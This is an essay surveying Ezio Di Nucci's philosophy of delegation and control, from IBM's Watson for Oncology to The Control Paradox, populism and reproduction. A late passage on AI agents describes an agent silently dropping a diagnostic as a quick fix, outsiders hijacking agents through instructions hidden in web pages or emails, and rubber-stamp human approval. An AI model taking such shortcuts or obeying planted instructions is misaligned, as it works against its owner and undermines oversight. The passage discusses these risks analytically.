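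McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, replied that her argument was "not a technoapocalyptic one" and that she had described opportunities as well as risks. She was right. Di Nucci had accurately quoted her phrase about a "significant threat to patient autonomy", but he left out the opportunities she had described.

Two years later, *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) suggested a way to test part of the dispute. Researchers could estimate Watson's effect on autonomy by measuring value-congruence, which is how well a patient's choice fits what matters to her. Research on decision aids for patients uses the same measure.

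### What to delegate, and why

Di Nucci returned to Watson in a chapter for *8 Cases i Medicinsk Etik*, a Danish collection of cases that he edited with Rasmus Thybo Jensen and Jeanette Bresson Ladegaard Knox. In the chapter's English version, *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) tell medical students that AI should scare them because it is "coming after your jobs". They add that it is after the programmers' jobs too and won't stop until it has taken over the whole world, as "technophobes and their extremist friends, the techno-apocalypsts" fear. They cite Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book on the future of AI, as an example.

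The tone is playful, and the authors go on to discuss several risks they take seriously. Still, the remarks suggest that Di Nucci did not take the idea of AI escaping human control very seriously at the time. He had used the same label for McDougall's far more modest concern, and neither text contains an argument against those who fear a takeover. He worried more about companies, and in a footnote to his reply to McDougall he called the "back-door privatisation of healthcare" a more serious concern than the ethical ones. In the DataEthics.eu interview he said, "We risk being medically colonized by big tech and big pharma," and warned that poor countries might buy expensive software and then have to close training programmes for young doctors.

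In the chapter, Di Nucci and his co-authors refine the distinction between decision support and decision-making. Because Watson supported the doctor's decision by producing its own answer to the question she had to decide, they describe a continuum, from doctors who give Watson's answer very little weight to doctors who let it choose. They say that hospitals constantly have to decide how much to rely on Watson. This is more realistic than the sharp line Di Nucci had drawn against McDougall. They also accept much of McDougall's point about values, saying that IBM turned a contested goal of treatment into the default by choosing disease-free survival.

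They then distinguish two reasons for delegating a task. In strategic delegation, we hand over a task because we expect the delegate to do it better, as when we call a plumber. In economic delegation, we do so to save time or other resources, as when people who could clean their own homes pay someone else to do it. IBM appealed to both in its marketing. It advertised that Watson could read 200 million pages in three seconds and detect patterns that humans may have missed, which is a strategic reason. It also advertised that Watson agreed with doctors in most cases and so left them free to care for patients, which is an economic reason.

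Di Nucci and colleagues argue that only a strategic reason, here the prospect of better treatment, could justify delegating the decision itself. An oncologist's recommendation matters because we want the patient to get the best treatment, so producing recommendations more cheaply doesn't justify giving up control over them. Di Nucci and colleagues see no strategic reason in Watson's case, so they recommend delegating decision support at most.

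This seems right for a hospital with good oncologists, but it is less clear elsewhere. The paper notes that saving resources in one place can improve a health system as a whole. If a program merely matched the specialists but let them see twice as many patients, more people might get good treatment. In a hospital with no oncologist, a program no better than an average one would still be an improvement, which gives the hospital a strategic reason to use it. The paper acknowledges that Watson might bring expertise to such places, but raises the question of how a hospital without experts could tell whether its advice was good.

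They also worry that oncologists may rely on Watson too much, getting used to its answers and no longer questioning them. Airlines address a similar risk by asking pilots to land by hand sometimes, even when the autopilot could do it, to keep up the skill. Di Nucci had spent a decade defending habit, but on his own account a habit is under our control only as long as we can step in, and an oncologist who can no longer judge Watson's recommendations can't do that.

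### Why agreement with experts proves little

Most of the evidence for Watson came from studies of concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendations agreed with those of a group of human experts. The results varied widely:

| Where | Agreement with local oncologists |
|---|---|
| Bangalore, India | lung cancer 96.4%, rectal 92.7%, colon 81.0% |
| Thailand | 83% overall: lung 91%, colorectal 89%, stomach 78%, breast 76% |
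| South Korea, several hospitals | about 40% |
| Copenhagen, 31 virtual patients | about 30% |

IBM used the Indian figures as a selling point on its blog. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that the Indian study disclosed funding from IBM and that the Thai study had IBM employees among its authors. They don't think this disqualifies the studies. They also note that both studies counted a case as agreement if the doctors' choice was in Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" category. A doctor and the program could therefore "agree" even when Watson had put a different treatment first.

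But suppose that agreement did mean recommending the same treatment, and that Watson and the oncologists agreed on 96 patients out of 100. They are right or wrong together on those 96, so Watson can do better than the oncologists on at most the other four, and it could also do worse on all four. If they agreed on every patient, Watson could not do better at all. A machine that outperforms experts has to disagree with them sometimes, and somebody has to check which recommendation was right in those cases to know that it outperforms them.

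Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, work through four possibilities:

- Watson and the doctors agree on the best available treatment. Watson confirms what they already knew and adds nothing new.
- They agree on a poor treatment. The doctors feel falsely secure, and the developers think the program works.
- They disagree and Watson is right. The program could save lives here, but only if the doctors follow it against their own judgement.
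- They disagree and the doctors are right. Following Watson would harm patients.

The rate of agreement does not show whether the two sides were both right or both wrong when they agreed, or which was right when they disagreed. Andrew Norden of IBM's Watson Health told Fierce Biotech that a study of 638 breast cancer cases, which found 90% agreement, was not designed to prove either side right or wrong, though he thought the figure validated the system as useful.

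By the same reasoning, low agreement doesn't show that Watson was bad. In the Copenhagen trial, about a third of its recommendations matched Danish practice, a third were somewhat similar and a third completely different. One doctor called the last group "seriously flawed". He and his colleagues blamed a program built on American guidelines, which gave weight to American studies that European doctors would discard. They may well have been right, but Tupasela and Di Nucci object mainly that nobody outside IBM could see how the program weighted the studies it used. IBM also kept releasing new versions, and many published studies did not specify the version used.

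Treatment recommendations are much harder to test than diagnoses, which researchers can often check against cases where they already know the answer. Clinical trials show what works for groups of similar patients, but applying their results to one person always takes judgement, and for many patients the relevant trials don't exist. In Watson's case, the New York oncologists who trained it largely set the standard. Di Nucci and colleagues suggest that the best sign of a superior machine might be that experts, after studying its evidence, often admit that they should follow it. Tupasela and Di Nucci would prefer to track patients' outcomes over many years. Hospitals could also run a randomised trial, assigning some patients to doctors who use the program and others to doctors who don't, and compare survival without knowing the right treatment for any individual.

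Concordance is better evidence for economic delegation, where the machine only has to be about as good as the experts. Even there, it is incomplete evidence because it counts every disagreement equally. A program that agrees with the doctors in 96 cases out of 100 and recommends something dangerous in the other four is not an adequate substitute. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that IBM's internal documents described some of Watson's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect.

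Because there is no clear standard, the chapter also argues that doctors must be able to follow Watson's reasons. In the DataEthics.eu interview Di Nucci went further, saying that we must always be able to explain every step of an algorithm. He had not asked this of people. The fire chief in *Mindlessness* saved his crew without knowing why he wanted them out. The difference may be that the floor's collapse minutes later showed that he was right, whereas an oncologist may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked, and may never learn whether another would have worked better.

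### When doctor and machine disagree

More than 70 medical institutions in China had introduced Watson for Oncology by 2018, but Rigshospitalet decided against it and the South Korean hospitals that had tested it showed little interest. In 2022 IBM sold the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division to an investment firm. Watson for Oncology is no longer in use, but doctors still face the question of what to do when a program's recommendation differs from their own.

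Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss an imaginary program that performs about as well as doctors. A 75-year-old patient arrives in hospital with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. The program recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor would rather give no treatment and watch the patient closely, partly because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding. Clinical guidelines don't settle the matter.

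Some philosophers say the doctor should defer to the program. Thomas Grote, who also wrote with Di Nucci on algorithms and control, and Philipp Berens have argued that deferring can be reasonable when the program has learned from many experts. Many guidelines instead require that a human be able to overrule the machine, but they rarely specify when she should. A third proposal is to ask another doctor, but this takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and it may only add a third opinion. Pozzi and colleagues reject all three as general rules. They think disagreement can be useful, for instance if it leads the doctor to consider a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the program had proposed. They also think agreement can be a problem, much as Tupasela and Di Nucci had argued.

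They argue against deference partly on the grounds that researchers often exaggerate how accurate medical AI is. This argument will weaken as the programs improve. They also argue that a doctor learns things from talking to a patient that a program may not be able to process, such as the patient's fear of bleeding. This returns to McDougall's point, because the fear affects which treatment is best for the patient, however accurate the program is.

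Di Nucci has become less confident that advice leaves the decision with the doctor. In a later interview with DataEthics.eu, *How Much are 10 Extra Life Years Worth?*, he says that medical AI is approved only as decision support, but that the burden of proof is shifting. If the machine finds cancer and the doctor does not, she now has to prove that she is right. If she simply ticks the box, he says, her control is probably not meaningful, and he asks how a doctor who doesn't understand a recommendation could refuse it.

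## The Control Paradox and later work, 2020 to 2026

Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* (2020) brings together his arguments about drones, cars and medical software and extends them to democratic politics. Its subtitle is *From AI to Populism*, though some catalogues list it as *From Technology to Populism*. The book starts from two events in a single week of March 2018. Newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The newspapers established that the firm obtained the data, but not that it changed many votes. The publisher's description goes further, saying that social media had "huge undue influence" on the election.

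The events resemble the two risks of delegation that Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio named in 2014: a routine that conflicts with our goals and an outsider who takes over. Uber's engineers had not designed the car's software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing, and the back-up driver, who could have braked, was looking at her phone. Most of the Facebook users couldn't intervene because they didn't know that the firm had their data.

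### What the paradox is

Di Nucci's control paradox is that people often introduce a technology to control some task better, then fear that it will take control away from them. He also states the paradox without mentioning fear: "in order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". This is consistent because he distinguishes control from controlling, and we can gain control by giving up controlling. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up the steering. If the car drives better than she does, and she can still tell it where to go and when to stop, she has more control than before over getting home safely. Di Nucci says successful delegation means "not having to do any direct controlling while remaining in control".

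He adds that trying to gain more control also raises the risk of losing it, and the distinction does not remove this risk. The car's software may fail, and a passenger who hasn't driven for years will be bad at taking over. This view is more cautious than the one in his 2016 post, where he attributed the fear of drones to a misunderstanding. If delegation carries a real risk, some of the fear is reasonable, and we need evidence about each device to know whether the gain is worth the risk.

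The chapters on technology cover drones and autonomous weapons, self-driving cars, smartphones, medical AI and video refereeing in football. Officials who watch replays now tell the referee when he may have made a clear mistake. He keeps the final decision, so this is decision support, like the support Watson gave oncologists. But a crowd that sees him run to a screen may well conclude that somebody else is in charge. In the smartphone chapter, Di Nucci distinguishes local from global control. For example, someone who follows her phone's directions has more control over reaching an address, but perhaps less over who knows where she has been.

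Di Nucci seems to have planned another chapter, "The Body Technologic: Automaticity and Habits". Some booksellers still display an outline that includes it, but the publisher's list of contents has no chapter of that name. The outline suggests that he saw his doctoral subject, what people do without thinking, as part of the same problem as robots and phones.

### From machines to governments

The political part of the book takes its theme from the slogan of the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, "take back control". The argument runs as follows:

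1. Citizens delegate power to elected representatives, and through them to experts, in order to be governed better.
2. By doing so they give up direct control over political decisions.
3. Many of them come to feel disempowered and neglected.
4. They turn to populists, who promise to give control back to the people.

Di Nucci suggests that the lack of direct control could be one motive for populism, and that a better understanding of delegation is a possible solution. He presumably thinks that citizens who understand the difference between controlling and having control will not mistake the loss of one for the loss of the other.

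Three psychological experiments in *The Control Motivation Function of Populist Attitudes* provide some evidence for the last step. The researchers got some participants to reason like populists, who see a good people facing a corrupt elite, and others like pluralists. Those who reasoned like populists felt more in control, most reliably of immediate goals such as winning an upcoming debate. The effect on their sense of control over their own lives was less consistent. So populist thinking seems to offer a sense of control to people who feel powerless, though the experiments did not test whether feeling powerless makes people populist. The researchers attribute the effect to feeling part of a large and forceful group. If they are right, people can feel more in control without recovering any power from their representatives, and a better theory of delegation might do little to change that.

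A more serious difficulty for Di Nucci's remedy is that some of the voters may be right that they have lost control. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* lists several causes of the sense of lost control behind populism, including trade shocks, automation and the steady transfer of policymaking to unelected experts and agencies. Citizens who complain about a regulator they cannot influence by voting are like the staff in the 2014 example who had no say over their office lights. They already understand delegation, and they need a way to reverse the decision or at least a say in it.

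In *Controlling the desire for control* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Innerarity follows Di Nucci in relating the fear of technology to populism. Few people understand how their devices work, and politics has become so complex that it is hard to see how the people could be in charge of it. Innerarity thinks it very reasonable to want both technology and politics under control, but difficult to achieve this without losing the benefits we wanted from machines and politicians. A government that had to ask voters about everything would be of little use to them.

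The comparison holds for the reasons people delegate and for their inability to check each step, but it works less well for taking the task back. A car's owner can switch it off, whereas dismissing a government takes a majority of voters and usually a wait of several years. Voters on the losing side also never chose this delegate. An electorate can therefore have a good deal of control over its government while each citizen has almost none, so a citizen who feels powerless isn't necessarily mistaken.

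Machines and governments also differ in what we ask of them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The passenger in the self-driving car sets the goal herself and delegates only the driving. Voters leave the choice of the country's goals partly to politicians, and they disagree about what would count as governing well. Many people also want a say in public decisions even where experts would decide better. So strategic delegation, to whoever will do the job best, doesn't fully describe voting.

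In one respect politicians are safer delegates than machines, because they can answer for what they do and know that they may have to. The book's last chapter is called "Delegating Responsibility?" Di Nucci's work with Santoni de Sio already implies that we can't delegate responsibility to machines, because they can't answer for what they do. A minister can take responsibility for a decision, but this doesn't obviously relieve the voters of responsibility if they knew what she intended when they elected her.

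### How others have used the book

Scholarly reviews of *The Control Paradox* are hard to find, and other writers use the phrase "control paradox" without connecting it with Di Nucci. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), for instance, uses it to mean that adding more technology to control an AI system makes the system more complex and weakens people's control over it. Di Nucci's paradox instead concerns the control that a technology gives us over something else.

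Mihaela Constantinescu, a philosopher in Bucharest, makes the fullest use of his idea in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025). She discusses avatars, which are digital or robotic replicas of real people that run on large language models and that their owners operate only part of the time. If an avatar translates a lecturer's words as she speaks, the lecturer has more control over the outcome, since her foreign audience can now follow her, but less over the process, since the model determines the wording. Constantinescu calls this the "proxy-control paradox".

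She thinks it raises a problem about blame, because listeners will naturally hold the lecturer responsible for whatever her avatar says. People even hold themselves responsible in such cases. In an experiment by Laura Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, participants experienced a humanoid robot's body as their own. When the robot insulted somebody in their voice without any input from them, they felt guilty and wanted to apologise.

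Constantinescu argues that an avatar's owner is responsible for what it does only if four conditions all hold. The owner must understand that the model will shape what the avatar does. Developers must have trained the model on data that reflect the owner's values and goals. The owner must be able to veto what the avatar does, and the avatar must in fact give the owner more control over the outcome. Otherwise, either the organisation behind the avatar is to blame or nobody is.

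The veto is the condition closest to Di Nucci's idea of control, and it can be hard to meet in translation. Constantinescu mentions the White House summit of 1987, where Ronald Reagan called himself and Mikhail Gorbachev adversaries. The American interpreter thought the Russian equivalent too hostile and said "competitors" instead, which was well received. A speaker who needs an interpreter can rarely notice such a change, and so can't veto it. The interpreter arguably served Reagan's purpose better than a literal translation would have, but changing a word could also have done damage, and Reagan would not have known until Gorbachev reacted.

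Di Nucci published the book before AI agents came into wide use, so applying the paradox to them goes beyond what he wrote. These programs carry out long tasks with access to files, accounts and other software. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It reads the output, changes the settings and resubmits the job, and the scientist gets her results without doing any of the controlling. But the agent's quickest fix may be against her interests, for instance if it drops a diagnostic. Outsiders can also turn an agent against its owner by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads. A human assistant has a reason to avoid bad shortcuts, because they could affect her future. When an agent causes a problem, people can only change the arrangements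 around it afterwards. Asking a person to approve each step may not help much either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without real checks, and that organisations may put a human in the chain merely to take the blame. Such a person has little control over what the agent does. Di Nucci's account of successful delegation still describes what owners of agents want, but an owner who can stop her agent at any time remains in control only if she finds out soon enough that she should stop it.

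### Reproduction, the family and the pandemic

After the book, Di Nucci wrote mostly about other subjects but kept using the notion of delegation. In *Delegating gestation or 'assisted' reproduction?*, a short 2022 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, he distinguishes helping someone do something from doing it on her behalf. If I help you do something intentional, we act together and both act intentionally, whereas if I do it on your behalf, only I act intentionally. His example is the difference between Belarus supporting Putin's invasion of Ukraine and Belarus doing Putin's dirty work for him, which could matter a great deal in deciding who is responsible.

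Di Nucci thinks the phrase "assisted reproduction" wrongly treats every case as assistance. It suggests that women need help, and it describes the prospective mother as a participant in something that may not be her action at all. If she delegates the pregnancy, she is in charge. He says the distinction between assistance and delegation doesn't depend on whether a human or a machine does the work, so it applies equally to a surrogate and an artificial womb.

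That may be true of the distinction, but the parents' control depends greatly on who or what the delegate is. In his earlier work, a person who delegates keeps control only if she can intervene or reverse the decision. Parents might have such powers over an artificial womb, but they should not have them over a surrogate, who is entitled to decide what happens to her own body. The claim that they are "in charge" of her pregnancy therefore seems more like a reason to worry about surrogacy than a defence of it.

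The article is part of a larger body of work on the family. From 2019 to 2023 the Danish Velux Foundation funded his group's research on how reproductive technology may change family relationships. According to the University of Copenhagen, the group asks whether families will and should still exist at the end of the century. Its members see a conflict between the value of family bonds, which involve favouring one's own relatives, and the inequality that this favouritism passes on.

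PhilPeople lists several papers that Di Nucci wrote with others on these questions. In one, Di Nucci and his co-authors examine the traditional picture of the family as a married heterosexual couple with their genetic children, which step-families and families with donor-conceived children do not fit. In another, they reject the idea that people who are childless against their will have a positive right to parenthood, which might include a right to another person's eggs, sperm or womb. The title refers instead to an "imperfect duty to benefit", which in philosophy means a duty that leaves some freedom about whom to help and how much. A third paper is about the possibility that artificial wombs could lead to new forms of oppression, for instance if people came to value pregnancy less.

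Di Nucci also edited *The Rowman & Littlefield handbook of bioethics* (2022) with Ji-Young Lee, who worked on the family project, and Isaac Wagner. Its 34 chapters cover subjects from organ markets to climate change. Di Nucci wrote the first chapter, on moral status, and Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand wrote the one on AI in medical practice.

During the pandemic he worked with Anne Lykkeskov on Denmark's response to COVID-19. Their project started from the complaint that governments had put the fight against the virus ahead of every other interest without openly weighing what this would cost. Attention and money tend to go to patients whom the public can see, at the expense of others, such as psychiatric patients, who may die later and less visibly. In a chapter on the Danish case, Lykkeskov and Di Nucci examine their government's appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that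 one should act against a serious threat before the evidence is complete. They doubt that the policy was a genuine application of the principle, and that the restrictions still look precautionary once one thinks beyond the emergency. This is a fair point, since lockdowns were themselves a large intervention with uncertain effects. (PhilPeople names the two of them as editors of the volume in which the chapter appeared, but the editor was Schweiger (2022), in *The Global and Social Consequences of the COVID-19 Pandemic*.)

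Di Nucci returned to populism in *The public health theory of populism* (*Bioethics*, 2023). In recent decades, public health measures have greatly improved the health of the working classes in much of the West. He argues that the electoral breakthroughs of populists may be a side effect of the success of these measures. This argument would fit well with *The Control Paradox* if people resented measures, such as smoking bans, that make them healthier by taking choices away from them.

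*Right-Wing Populism, Social Identity Theory, and Resistance to Public Health Measures* cites studies that seem to point the opposite way, suggesting that right-wing populist parties gain support when a population's health declines. Both claims could be true, since health can improve over decades and still get worse in particular towns just before an election. But much else changed in those decades, including trade, immigration and the media. To support Di Nucci's theory, one would have to show that, among otherwise similar places, populists did better where public health policy had achieved more.

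Di Nucci is still a professor in Copenhagen and leads the bioethics group there. Since 2023 he seems to have published much less on AI than on reproduction and the family, and he does not appear to have been prominent in the public debate about AI agents or the most advanced models. The main exception is his chapter in the 2024 handbook on meaningful human control.
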